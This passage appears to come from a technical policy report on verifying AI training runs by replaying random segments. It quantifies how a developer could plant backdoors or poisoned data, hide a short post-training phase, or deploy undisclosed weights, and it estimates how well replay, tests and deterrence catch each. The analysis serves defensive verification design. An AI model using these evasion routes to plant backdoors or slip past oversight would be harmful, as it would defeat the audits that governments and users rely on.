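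The last possible obstacle is that a concentrated change may leave a visible jump in the weights, which would show the verifier where to look. The smallest addition that Choi and colleagues could see as a spike was 1/32 of a segment's data. The 250 documents are about a thousandth of a 419-million-token segment, roughly 30 times less. They would also leave the result of the test for skipped data almost unchanged. Hu and colleagues needed about half a million documents, which would be easier to notice because they would fill a quarter of a segment. If these documents replaced declared data instead of adding to it, the verifier would have to rely on the test for skipped data.

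### Poison in the declared data

A developer can also plant a backdoor without falsifying any segment, by putting the poisoned documents in the declared dataset, committing to them, and training exactly as it promised. As with forbidden text in a declared dataset, the false fraction is then zero, and even replaying the entire run does not help, because replay doesn't show whether the declared data are harmless. *SciCheck* has the same limit by design, because it checks that a run followed its published plan and takes the plan as given.

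The rule that a hash of the dataset must determine the data order gives no protection here. The 250 documents worked in random positions, so a cheater can accept whatever order the hash produces.

The developer may not know that the training data is poisoned. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an outsider could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of one widely used training dataset. That is more than the 0.1% that Hu and colleagues needed. If an honest developer trained on such data, the run would be compromised even though the developer's record of it was truthful.

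Replay also fails if nobody checks that the training in the transcript produced the model people use. A developer could hand over an accurate transcript, then add a backdoor in further training and release that version. The scheme described in *SciCheck* leaves this gap, which the paper proposes closing by comparing hashes to confirm that each segment starts where the previous one ended and that the last one ends at the submitted model. *OVIG* requires both checks before it draws any segments.

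With those checks in place, replay forces the cheater to put the poison either in a false segment, which might be randomly selected for replay, or in the declared data, where an auditor can look for it.

### Searching the data

Anthropic describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the defender can then inspect the data and the model. Having the developer commit to its dataset strengthens this advantage, because if someone discovers a trigger years later, the verifier can search the committed data for it to see whether the developer declared the poisoned documents.

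Finding the poisoned documents without knowing the trigger is much harder. The main dataset that O'Brien and colleagues used held about 410 million documents. An auditor who read a random 1% of them would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one of 250 poisoned documents, but would have to read 4.1 million documents and recognize the poisoned one. An automated filter that wrongly flagged one harmless document in a thousand would raise about 410,000 false alarms across the whole dataset.

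The filter would also have to find most of the poison. In the gibberish experiment, 100 poisoned documents were too few to work, so an auditor would have to remove at least 60% of 250 to get down to a number that failed. A developer can raise that share by adding more documents, to 96% with 2,500 and 99.6% with 25,000. The safe number may be different for a harmful behavior, and nobody would know it in advance.

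Poisoned documents full of random characters are fairly easy for a filter to spot. Hu and colleagues warn that a filter would have little basis for flagging their most effective documents, which read like ordinary technical writing. Souly and colleagues also cite work in which a model learned a response to a prompt that never appeared in its training data, so searching the data for the trigger would find nothing.

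An auditor can make the job easier by checking where the data came from. Hu and colleagues suggest preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight. That should help against outsiders, but it is less useful against a developer, who can produce the poisoned documents itself and give them a plausible origin.

### Testing the finished model

Ordinary tests of the finished model are even less likely to find a backdoor. Souly and colleagues' poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean one on seven standard benchmarks. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general tests, against 58.3% for a clean model. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned agents issued the harmful command in at most 0.06% of samples.

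A tester can't try every possible trigger, because three words chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form 125 trillion phrases. Trying a phrase similar to the trigger may not reveal the backdoor either. Just after poisoning, Souly and colleagues' model sometimes reacted to such phrases, but it mostly stopped doing so during later clean training, which also weakened the backdoor itself.

Researchers have more specialized methods, and Souly and colleagues review their limits:

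- A monitor can flag strange inputs that might contain a trigger, but plenty of harmless inputs are strange too.
- Rewording each input may remove the trigger, unless the trigger is something about the meaning that survives rewording.
- Further training on clean data, sometimes after removing suspicious parts of the network, can weaken a backdoor but may fail in large models.
- Other methods try to reconstruct a likely trigger from the model, or train a classifier to tell poisoned models from clean ones.

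If a test finds a backdoor, the verifier has strong evidence that something is wrong and could then replay the whole run to see whether the declared data was the cause. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence that the model is clean, especially when the developer may have tried the same tests before submitting it.

For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking each action before the computer carries it out. The trigger can be hidden, but the agent still has to issue the harmful command, and a person or another program can block it. Such checks would not have stopped the altered predictions in *OVIG*'s test, because they looked like any other answer.

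## Adding a capability in a short phase

A developer may also want to hide an ordinary skill that needs no trigger, such as carrying out long research tasks. It could declare the main run truthfully and teach the skill in a short extra phase. Developers already finish their models in a similar way, through post-training. This includes fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards good attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes post-training as moderately compute-intensive and the main run as highly compute-intensive.

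### Drawing out a skill and teaching one

A strong model often has abilities that it rarely shows until someone draws them out. The standard early survey of how little this can cost is by Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They expressed each improvement as the amount of extra main-run compute that would have had the same effect. If a model trained with C operations reaches a certain score after the improvement, and an unimproved model would need C′ operations to reach it, then

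**compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C**

A gain of 5 on a test means the improvement helped as much on that test as training with five times the compute would have. Most of the improvements studied had gains above 5, and the fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute.

| Improvement | Gain on the tests it suited best | Extra training, as a share of the main run |
|---|---|---|
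| Worked examples in the prompt | More than 26 | None |
| Using a web browser | More than 13 | 0.01% |
| Using a calculator, a search engine and other tools | More than 20 | 0.1% |
| Following instructions | More than 3,900 | 0.31% |
| Learning from a larger model's explanations | About 10 | 2.5% |
| Further training on cleaned technical text | More than 67 | 10% |

Training a model to follow instructions made it far better at that task but no better on many other language tests. This suggests that the training mostly brought out abilities the model already had. The improvement in the first row needs no training, so a developer has no reason to falsify a record to get it, and a verifier can only find it by testing the model.

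The most expensive row involves teaching the model more technical material. That fits with O'Brien and colleagues' failure to restore missing biology with 305 million tokens, and with the experience of Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. *A technical report on Composer 2*, by Rush, describes how Cursor trained an existing open model on more code to deepen its knowledge before using reinforcement learning. The better the model predicted text after the first phase, the more it gained from the second. A short phase may therefore achieve little if the base model lacks the underlying knowledge.

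Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single estimate. The gains they estimate apply to particular kinds of task, so a gain of 20 in arithmetic doesn't make a model 20 times better in general.

Newer work covers skills that take many steps. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes training small models to plan trips with tools, using 1,198 successful examples from a stronger model and then 1,000 practice tasks. The model attempted each task eight times in each of five passes, which makes 40,000 attempts of up to 30,000 tokens each, or up to 1.2 billion tokens in total. If the base model had trained on 15 trillion tokens, the practice would have added only about 0.01% to its compute.

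The largest of those models had 7 billion parameters. *Glasseek* (2026) reports training a 9-billion-parameter model to search for information, using about 240 GPU-hours for fine-tuning and 1,536 for reinforcement learning. If the GPUs were H100s running at full theoretical speed, they performed about 6 × 10^21 operations, less than 1% of what it takes to train a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens. The true share would be much smaller because chips never reach full speed.

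These costs are also falling. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) reports that its model matched an earlier research agent's average score after 140 steps of reinforcement learning instead of 1,900, for about $1,700 instead of more than $30,000. Its developers credit a better way of grading answers. Part of the saving depends on hardware and rental prices, but the earlier agent also needed 6.8 times as many attempts. A verifier therefore can't estimate the minimum training needed for a skill once and rely on that estimate for years.

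### Matching the frontier takes more

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports how much computing the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used to turn its general model, DeepSeek-V3, into one that reasons through problems at length. The company used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours to train a first version and for about 80 hours to train the final one. Creating examples for fine-tuning took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total is about 147,000 GPU-hours, or 5.3% of the 2.788 million that *DeepResearchEval* (2026) quotes for training V3.

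The share of operations was probably smaller. Reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text, which uses chips less efficiently than the main run does. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips reach 5% to 20% of their theoretical speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15% to 35% in the main run. On those assumptions, the added work took 2.6 × 10^22 to 1.0 × 10^23 operations, or 0.8% to 3.2% of V3's training.

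Since late 2024, developers have put more of their compute into reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports experiments on how to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to about 28% for a 680-million-parameter one. Those models are very small, and shares somewhat above or below the best one did almost as well, so the trend is more informative than the exact figures.

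Cursor reports a far higher share for Composer 2.5, a commercial programming model built on the open model Kimi K2.5. It says that 85% of the compute behind Composer 2.5 went into additional training and reinforcement learning, 5.7 times as much as the base model took. The figure is Cursor's own, covers a specialized product, and does not separate reinforcement learning from the other additional training.

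If leading models spend a share ρ of their total compute on post-training, a cheater who wants to match them from a finished base model has to hide

**hidden training ÷ main run = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)**

The table applies this to a main run of 1,000 equal segments, assuming that the hidden training replaces declared training that uses the same number of operations.

| Hidden training | Share of the main run | False segments | Chance that 29 draws include one |
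|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, as in the 2023 survey | 0.1% | 1 | 3% |
| Following instructions, as in the 2023 survey | 0.31% | 4 | 11% |
| Reasoning, on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 | 0.8% to 3.2% | 8 to 32 | 21% to 62% |
| Post-training at 20% of total compute | 25% | 250 | Almost 100% |
| Post-training at 28% of total compute | 39% | 389 | Almost 100% |
| Post-training at 85% of total compute | 570% | More than the run contains | Does not apply |

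As developers spend more on post-training, a cheater has to hide more to keep up with them. The training needed to add a narrow skill does not depend on what competitors spend, so the first two rows would stay about the same.

More efficient methods could also bring the larger figures down. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3, OpenAI's early reasoning models. It also argues that if a model can already solve a task when given more time, giving it that time is often cheaper than training it further. But reinforcement learning can also let a model solve tasks that it couldn't have solved with any amount of extra time, and a cheater would most need a hidden phase for those tasks.

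### A hidden phase inside the declared record

Suppose a developer declares a run of 5 × 10^26 operations and hides a phase of 10^24 inside it. That is roughly 10 to 40 times the compute that turned V3 into R1, yet it is only 0.2% of the declared run, or two segments out of 1,000. The verifier makes 29 draws, which leaves 971 segments unchecked. The chance that at least one of the two false segments is among those drawn is

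**1 − (971 ÷ 1,000) × (970 ÷ 999) = 5.7%**

So the cheater would get away with it about 94% of the time.

Counting chip-hours makes this cheat slightly riskier. At the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges, reinforcement learning takes twice as much chip time per operation as the main run, so the cheater would have to falsify four segments instead of two to free enough chip-hours. 29 draws would then catch the cheat 11% of the time. If nobody counts chip-hours, the cheater could fit the whole phase between two declared checkpoints and falsify only one segment.

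A jump in the weights might reveal that single segment, but reinforcement learning often makes small updates. In *Glasseek*, the learning rate was 20 times lower for reinforcement learning than for fine-tuning. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect attacks that change the weights only slightly.

The verifier can do better if the developer declares post-training separately and the cheater has hidden the phase there. The next table shows the result when all 29 draws come from that part of the record, which again contains two false segments.

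| Declared post-training, as a share of the run | Segments in post-training | Chance that 29 draws include a false one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 83% |
| 10% | 100 | 50% |
| 28% | 280 | 20% |
| 50% | 500 | 11% |

This works well only while post-training is a small part of the run. It also leaves the main run unchecked, so a cheater who knew the rule would hide the phase there. The verifier would have to make enough draws from both the main run and post-training.

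It also has to define segments by compute, because reinforcement learning uses few steps and each one takes a lot of compute. The phase in *Glasseek* lasted 100 steps, and each step took about 15 GPU-hours. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the whole phase would count as one segment.

### Training after the last declared checkpoint

A cheater can avoid falsifying any segment by training the model further after the declared run ends. Replay would not detect this, just as it would not detect a backdoor added then, so the verifier has to check that the deployed weights match the final weights in the transcript.

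A verifier with access to the deployed file can compare hashes using almost no compute. The comparison has to cover everything the system loads, because a developer can leave the original weights unchanged and store a new skill in a small set of added weights, like those Xia and colleagues trained. Developers also have honest reasons to change the final weights, such as saving memory by storing them less precisely. They would have to declare the conversion so that the verifier could repeat it and hash the result.

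A matching file doesn't prove that the developer's servers are running it. Scher and Thiergart suggest testing models inside trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that run only code both sides have approved. The verifier could then confirm that the tested weights match those used in training or deployment. Scher and Thiergart expect simple versions soon but warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. They also describe a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip and compare the chip's memory with the declared work. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

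These checks still fail if the developer gives the verifier the declared model and keeps the improved one for internal use. Compute accounting might reveal the extra training, but only if it is very precise. At the efficiencies that Epoch AI assumes, 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning would take 59,000 to 234,000 H100 chip-days. That is between 0.25% and 1% of the declared run's chip time, if that run had 25% efficiency. Because reinforcement learning consists largely of generating text, the extra work could also look like ordinary use of a finished model.

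Honest reinforcement learning makes the accounting less precise too. If the verifier assumes an efficiency of 5% and the developer achieves 20%, three-quarters of the chip-hours allowed for the declared training are left over for undeclared work.

### Data that arise during training

In reinforcement learning, most of the training text doesn't exist when the run starts. At each step, the model writes several answers to each task, a grader scores them, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The next answers come from the adjusted model. In *Glasseek*, the model wrote eight answers to each of 16 tasks per step, or 12,800 answers over the phase, and nobody could have declared their contents in advance.

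So the dataset-based seed that Choi and colleagues use to stop a developer from shaping its data doesn't work here. But the developer can still record the answers as they appear, and a verifier can still replay an update from them.

A developer could commit in advance to the starting weights, the tasks, the grader, the settings and the random seed used to sample the model's answers. It could then commit to each step's answers and scores before starting the next step. To check a segment, the verifier would have to regenerate the answers as well as recompute the updates.

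Regenerating the answers is the harder part, because a tiny rounding difference can change one word and then everything the model writes after it. Tolerating small differences in the weights doesn't help with this. Exact arithmetic would solve the problem, but it slows training.

Without exact arithmetic, the verifier could calculate how likely the declared model was to produce each recorded answer. That would show whether the answers were plausible, but not whether the developer had recorded all of them. A developer could choose the training data by recording only some of the declared model's answers.

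Training with live tools also complicates verification, because a search agent learns partly from web pages that may have changed by the time the verifier replays the segment. The developer would have to save each page, and the verifier would need a way to confirm that the saved copy was genuine.

A truthful record may not reveal what the grader teaches the model, either. DeepSeek found that its model could exploit biases in the grader that scored helpfulness, earning higher scores while getting worse at complex reasoning. DeepSeek did not intend this, but a dishonest developer could declare a grader or a set of tasks that teaches something forbidden. Every segment would be true, as with poisoned documents in a declared dataset, so the verifier would have to examine the tasks and the grader.

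### How rules count additional training

Policymakers have not agreed on how to treat this stage. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes a disagreement over whether compute limits should cover only the main run or also later training and use.

The European Union counts later training, but it treats the original developer differently from a company that modifies someone else's model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret the AI Act. In the text reproduced by PPC Land (2025), a company that modifies another developer's model normally takes on a provider's legal duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations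 for models in the highest-risk category.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls this a high threshold that most fine-tuning will not reach, and says the guidelines are not legally binding. By this test, another company could have given V3 the extra training that produced R1 without becoming the provider of a new model. Cursor says its additional training was about 17 times the threshold.

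The one-third test never applies to the original developer, as the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) also notes. The Commission treats everything the developer does after the main run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle, and expects the developer to assess risks throughout. For models in the highest-risk category, fine-tuning and generating private training data both count toward total compute, including the compute spent on answers the developer discards.

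These rules close an obvious loophole for honest developers but do much less to expose dishonest ones, because the guidelines allow compute estimates to be off by as much as 30%. On a declared run of 5 × 10^26 operations, that margin is 1.5 × 10^26 operations, or 150 times the hidden phase in the example.

Treaty proposals rarely set a separate limit for post-training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, of which four give compute thresholds and only one gives a number for post-training. That proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and post-training above 10^23. Runs above 10^22 would need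 approval and monitoring, and could use only methods on an approved list.

The draft counts any further training of a pre-agreement model as post-training, so a developer cannot keep training an old model up to the higher limit. But R1's added training falls roughly at or below the lower limit, so the compute limit alone might allow another improvement of that kind, and the approval process would have to stop it.

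Limiting the size of the main run also makes replay more useful. A hidden phase of 10^23 operations is 0.02% of a declared run of 5 × 10^26. If that run is divided into 1,000 segments, the phase would fill a fifth of one. In the largest new run the draft allows, the same phase would fill 100 of the 1,000 segments, and replaying 29 segments drawn at random would catch it about 95% of the time.

Scher and colleagues would also require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. At full theoretical speed, an unmonitored cluster of that size could perform 10^23 operations in about 73 days. At the efficiency that Epoch AI assumes for reinforcement learning, it would take one to four years. That is a reasonable barrier today, but better methods could teach the same skill with fewer operations. The draft allows for this by letting the head of its technical body change the compute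 limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change could stand for 30 days, after which the United States and China would have to approve it.

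## From the minimum fraction to a detection target

A verifier does better to base the number of reruns on the gain the rule should prevent than on its budget. It can work out the smallest false fraction that would give a cheater that gain, then decide how many segments to draw.

Designers of verification schemes often leave open how much of a training run a cheater must falsify to gain anything. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya describes a system for rival states in which evasion should be "either very likely to be caught, or too small to be consequential", then asks readers what scale of evasion would be consequential. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed a cryptographic scheme in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. Its default settings catch deviations in 1% of the numbers it samples from.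 They call the 1% a tuning choice and list the smallest fraction a rational cheater could exploit as an open problem.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already bases its detection target on how much material a cheater could use. Its inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and they plan their measurements around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb. The IAEA sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These weights are fixed, so they make up a smaller share of the material in a larger plant and are harder to notice there, much as a hidden run of a given size takes up less of a larger declared run. The amount needed for a bomb is fairly stable because it depends on physics, although critics argue that the IAEA's figures are too high. AI has no similarly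 stable amount, because better training methods keep reducing the data and compute that a given skill requires.

### How many draws each minimum requires

The chance that k draws miss every false segment is at most (1 − f)^k. To keep that chance at or below some level τ, the verifier needs

**k ≥ ln(τ) ÷ ln(1 − f)**

For a 95% chance of detection, τ is 0.05, and the number of draws needed is about 3 ÷ f when f is small. Catching a cheater who falsifies a tenth as much of the run therefore takes about ten times as many draws.

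| False fraction | Draws for a 95% chance of detection | Share of a 10,000-segment run replayed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.05% |
| 10% | 29 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 299 | 3% |
| One segment in 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |

The first three draw counts are enough for a run of any length. The last comes from the exact rule for a single false segment, k ÷ n. The general formula would give almost 30,000 draws for a run with only 10,000 segments, because it allows for drawing the same segment twice.

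Random replay therefore works well against a developer that diverts half of a declared run to a secret model. It works even better against a data mix changed throughout training, because every segment is false and one precise replay exposes it. Hiding a run of 10^25 operations inside one of 5 × 10^26 falsifies 2% of the segments, which takes 149 draws to catch. A packed swap of late training data falsifies between 0.1% and 1.2%, and at the lower end the verifier needs up to 3,000 draws. The verifier would have to replay 95% of the run to catch a backdoor packed into one segment, or 78% to catch a narrow skill taught in two, which is close to training the model again.

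If the verifier replays a share φ of the run, each false segment escapes with probability 1 − φ, and the chance that all F escape is at most (1 − φ)^F. This is the same formula with the roles of replayed and false segments exchanged, so it gives the same numbers. A verifier that replays 1% of a run has a 95% chance of catching a cheater only if at least 299 segments are false. If it replays 10%, the threshold falls to 29. Cutting each segment into ten would turn those 29 false segments into about 290, and the verifier could then replay about 1% of the run instead of 10%.

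These shares assume that one party replays each segment once. In *OVIG*, every committee member replays every segment drawn. With five members, 299 draws from 10,000 segments would take 15% of the training compute instead of 3%.

Choi and colleagues suggest that the verifier could reduce its own share of the work by asking the developer to retrain a chosen segment with more closely spaced checkpoints, then repeating the request until the pieces are small enough to replay. If the original segment was false and the retraining still ends at the declared checkpoint, at least one piece must also be false, but the verifier still has to find it.

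### When honest segments fail

More draws also produce more false alarms. If honest segments failed independently at 0.43%, the worst rate for single steps under *OVIG*'s strictest limits, a check with 299 draws would reject 72% of honest runs. Rejecting fewer than 1% of them would require an honest failure rate of about 0.003% per segment.

Exact replay removes rounding noise but not hardware faults. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a rate of one silent data corruption, an error the machine does not report, per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. They estimate that a run the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would contain 100 to 1,000 of them. If each one spoiled a different segment of a 10,000-segment run, 299 draws would hit about 3 to 30 bad segments even if the developer had done nothing wrong. They also list as an open problem whether statistical tests can distinguish such faults from deliberate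 changes.

A failed segment therefore cannot count as proof of cheating. Cankaya points out that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a violation, but a cheater who can blame a malfunction has less to fear. The paper proposes that both sides agree beforehand on a series of increasingly revealing investigations, which must end by attributing the failure to error or malice. Until such a procedure exists, a 95% chance of drawing a false segment gives the verifier a less than 95% chance of establishing a violation.

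### Tests on every segment

Random draws are poor at catching concentrated cheats, so the verifier also needs checks that cover every segment. The best-developed examples are the statistical tests by Choi and colleagues, which look for signs that the model memorized its declared data.

Their figure of 1.3% of the training compute assumes that running a model on a text takes a third as much compute as training on it. The same compute would be enough to replay 130 randomly chosen segments out of 10,000. That would find a cheat confined to ten segments only about 12% of the time.

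The tests are most valuable for limiting how tightly a cheater can pack a data swap. If the cheater has to spread a swap over ten segments instead of filling one, the verifier needs to replay only 26% of the run, rather than 95%, for a 95% chance of detection.

That limit is based on experiments with fairly small models, and the tests can still miss a change as small as a simple backdoor. Choi and colleagues also warn that someone might combine several attacks to get past defenses that work against each one separately.

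The verifier can also check, with almost no extra work, that the checkpoints across all segments form an unbroken chain. *OVIG* has the developer commit to one ordered list of checkpoints instead of a separate start and end for each segment, so a developer cannot submit segments that each pass replay but do not join up. The verifier also confirms that weights that should have stayed frozen did not change. A developer who departs from the declared training then has to falsify at least one segment, which the verifier still has to find by replay or some other test.

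### Replaying short phases in full

If a phase is short, the verifier can replay all of it. Replaying a late data phase that fills 12 of 1,000 segments takes 1.2% of the run's compute. To have a 95% chance of finding a single false segment in that phase, the verifier would have to replay 95% of it, so replaying the rest adds very little.

Full replay is most useful near the end of training, where the other defenses are weakest. Unlike partial replay, it is certain to find a single false segment, provided the check is precise enough to recognize it.

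The chip time needed for a full replay depends on how much post-training the developer declares. At the midpoints of Epoch AI's efficiency estimates, replaying reinforcement learning that accounts for 5% of a run's operations would take about 9.5% of the run's chip time. If post-training used a quarter or more of a model's compute, full replay would be hard to justify as a routine check.

The verifier still needs to sample the rest of the run at random, because a cheater who knows which phases the verifier replays in full can move the false segments elsewhere.

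### Cryptographic proof

Replay and statistical tests both require the verifier to handle the developer's weights and data, or to trust a secure facility that does. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this. It is a short file that shows someone carried out a computation correctly, without revealing its inputs.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose the following procedure for training:

- Before the run, the developer publishes hashes of its training specification, dataset and starting weights. The auditor commits to a secret random seed.
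- During the run, the developer's chips publish fingerprints of intermediate results at every step. A device that the auditor attaches to the network cables takes fingerprints of the traffic between machines.
- After the record closes, the auditor reveals the seed, which determines the steps to check. The developer reruns the chosen calculations and produces proofs that they match the fingerprints.

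Little of this exists yet. They mainly measured how much training slows down when it is made exactly repeatable. On eight H100 chips, this slowed a 7-billion-parameter model by 1.6% with short texts and 8.2% with long ones. They estimate the time and money needed for the proofs from the number of operations involved. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, they expect that proving one training step would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost about $14,000.

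They think a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months if work on the open problems goes well. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, the part of a training step that computes how to adjust each weight. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a full language model in the arithmetic that GPUs use, and the next goal is a model with a million parameters. If that fails, they would have to redesign the scheme. Many leading models also use reinforcement learning and a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each piece of text through only some of the model's weights, and the scheme does not yet cover either.

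The scheme would also prove only a sample of the steps, so its chance of finding a single bad step is about equal to the fraction of steps it checks. The suggested package of checks would cost about $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million training budget, but it includes full proofs of only ten steps in a run of 100,000. Proving all of them at $14,000 each would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the training budget.

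Even the proof of a "full" step checks only 4,605 randomly chosen entries in each large matrix. This sample is almost certain to expose errors in 1% of the entries, but it would miss errors in one out of 10,000 entries 63% of the time. Checking every entry would take roughly 100,000 times as much computation.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mention a possible upgrade that would combine the proofs of all the steps into one, but they do not consider it ready to deploy. For now, their approach improves on replay mainly in secrecy and helps much less against cheating confined to one segment.

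### When a small chance of being caught is enough

There is a good argument for setting the detection target below 95%. A cheater weighs the chance of being caught against the penalty, so even a low chance can deter if the penalty is high enough.

*OVIG* works this out for a company hired to fine-tune a model. The company puts down a deposit and receives a fee R if its work passes the audit. If the work fails, it loses the fee and an amount L from its deposit. Let η be the chance that honest work fails and C the cost of doing the work honestly. The company's expected profit from honest work is then

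**(1 − η) × R − C − η × L**

A cheating company spends C′ instead of C, gains an extra prize V if nobody notices, and gets caught with probability p. Its expected profit is

**(1 − p) × (R + V) − C′ − p × L**

Honest work pays better when the first amount is larger than the second, which simplifies to

**(p − η) × (R + L) > (C − C′) + (1 − p) × V**

The left side is the additional risk of losing the fee and deposit. The right side is the money saved by cheating, plus the prize multiplied by the chance of keeping it.

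Suppose a job pays $1.2 million and costs $1 million to do honestly. A company that skips a tenth of the training saves $100,000, and a single random draw has a 10% chance of catching it. With *OVIG*'s cautious figure of 0.5% for η, cheating adds 9.5 percentage points to the risk of losing the fee, which costs the company $114,000 on average. That is more than it saves, so one draw is enough to make honest training more profitable, even without a deposit.

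The result changes when the cheater wants a prize instead of a saving. A backdoor takes about as much compute as honest training, so C − C′ is close to zero and the condition becomes

**(R + L) ÷ V > (1 − p) ÷ (p − η)**

| Chance of catching the cheat | Fee and deposit at risk, as a multiple of the prize |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 9.5 |
| 1% | 198 |
| 0.5% or less | No amount is enough |

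Ten draws have a 1% chance of finding one false segment in a thousand. If a backdoor were worth $100 million to the company, the fee and deposit would have to total almost $20 billion to deter cheating. With five draws, the chance of catching the cheat would be no higher than the chance of failing an honest company, so no deposit would be large enough.

A low chance of detection can therefore deter a worker who cheats to save compute, but not one who plants a backdoor, which is more important to prevent. Saving a lot of compute requires falsifying a lot of the run, which raises p, and the worker's gain is limited by the price of the job. A backdoor can require falsifying only a tiny fraction of the run. The value of secretly controlling a model that a government relies on has no obvious upper limit, and no state would deposit enough money with a rival to match it.

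States do have other things to lose, such as the agreement itself. Cankaya also notes that a cheater who wants to remain hidden has to get past every layer of detection every time. If a developer has to cheat in 20 separate audits, each with a 10% chance of catching it, its combined chance of getting caught is 88%. That argument suits violations that a developer must repeat, such as exceeding a compute limit in each new model, but a developer may need to plant a backdoor only once.

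### Coarse and fine targets

The choice of target also depends on how much an agreement tries to control. Cankaya expects checks on totals, such as a model's training compute or the split between training and use, to be too coarse to stop covert AI development. The paper gives examples of rules that such totals say little about:

- Models must reason in text that human supervisors can follow.
- Developers must report models during and after training.
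- Only approved models may run, even inside a company.
- Nobody may use models for purposes such as covert influence campaigns.

Cankaya wants to check rules like these using evidence that identifies every forward pass, meaning each time a model processes an input. A verifier could in principle search that evidence for anything the parties agreed to prohibit, including under rules they added later. Cankaya is unsure whether this goal is too ambitious and asks readers which goals the field should pursue instead.

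Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue for a narrower goal. A developer that secretly exceeds a compute cap must use a larger model, more data or more training steps than it declared, and each leaves its own trace. A larger model's weights do not fit the declared dimensions, or its calculations pass through more layers than the specification allows. The device on the network cables counts the exchanges between machines, so extra steps show up as a mismatch between the count and the declaration.

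For extra data, they calculate how many random checks of the training inputs the verifier needs. If the developer used α times as much data as it declared, a share 1 ÷ α of the inputs will match the declaration, and Q checks find a mismatch with probability

**1 − α^(−Q)**

Two checks give a 99% chance of catching a cheater who trained on ten times the declared data. The same chance takes seven checks if the cheater used twice the declared data, and 49 if they used 10% more. For a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, enforcing a compute cap this way would cost an estimated $15,000 to $25,000, compared with an estimated $7 million to $14 million for 500 to 1,000 full-step proofs aimed at any kind of cheating.

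Those reductions are projections, and the formula assumes that the extra data is spread over the run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keep the larger amount of checking as their default, partly because further analysis might uncover special cases that the lighter checks miss. Still, a difference of several hundredfold leaves plenty of room for error, so an agreement that only needs a compute cap should not require much more than the lighter checks.

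Cankaya is right that a cap would not protect against harms that come from what a model learned or how people use it. A backdoor, for example, does not change total compute. But finer evidence does not remove the need for a detection target. Cankaya's system would record everything and then audit random samples, so the audits would still usually miss a violation in one record out of millions.

### A target for an imagined agreement

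Suppose several countries agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10^26 operations or train one on a certain branch of biology. A developer declares a run exactly at the cap. It uses 15 trillion tokens and consists of 10,000 equal segments, each with 10^22 operations and 1.5 billion tokens.

For the compute cap, the negotiators decide they can tolerate a lead of up to ten weeks. If the agreement has slowed AI progress as much as Rahman's strict scenario assumes, a ten-week lead corresponds to about 10% extra compute. They therefore set the cap 10% below the level that worries them and ask the verifier to catch any run that exceeds the cap by 10% or more.

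For the banned subject, the negotiators have to rely on expert judgment, because the experiments leave a very wide range. Suppose the experts conclude that a developer would need at least 15 billion tokens of the banned material to make a model dangerous. That is 0.1% of the data, or enough to fill ten segments.

Without other tests, the developer could pack the extra compute into one segment and the banned text into ten, so the verifier would have to replay 95% of the run to enforce the cap and 26% to enforce the data ban. The parties therefore also agree to test every segment. The verifier will replay any segment in which the weights move more than twice as far as usual, or in which the developer might have skipped more than a tenth of the declared data.

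| | Compute cap | Banned subject |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to prevent | A lead of ten weeks | Dangerous knowledge of the subject |
| What the gain requires | 10% extra compute | 15 billion tokens |
| False segments if packed freely | 1 | 10 |
| Draws for 95% detection | 9,500 | About 2,600 |
| False segments if the tests limit packing | 334 | 100 |
| Draws for 95% detection | 89 | 299 |

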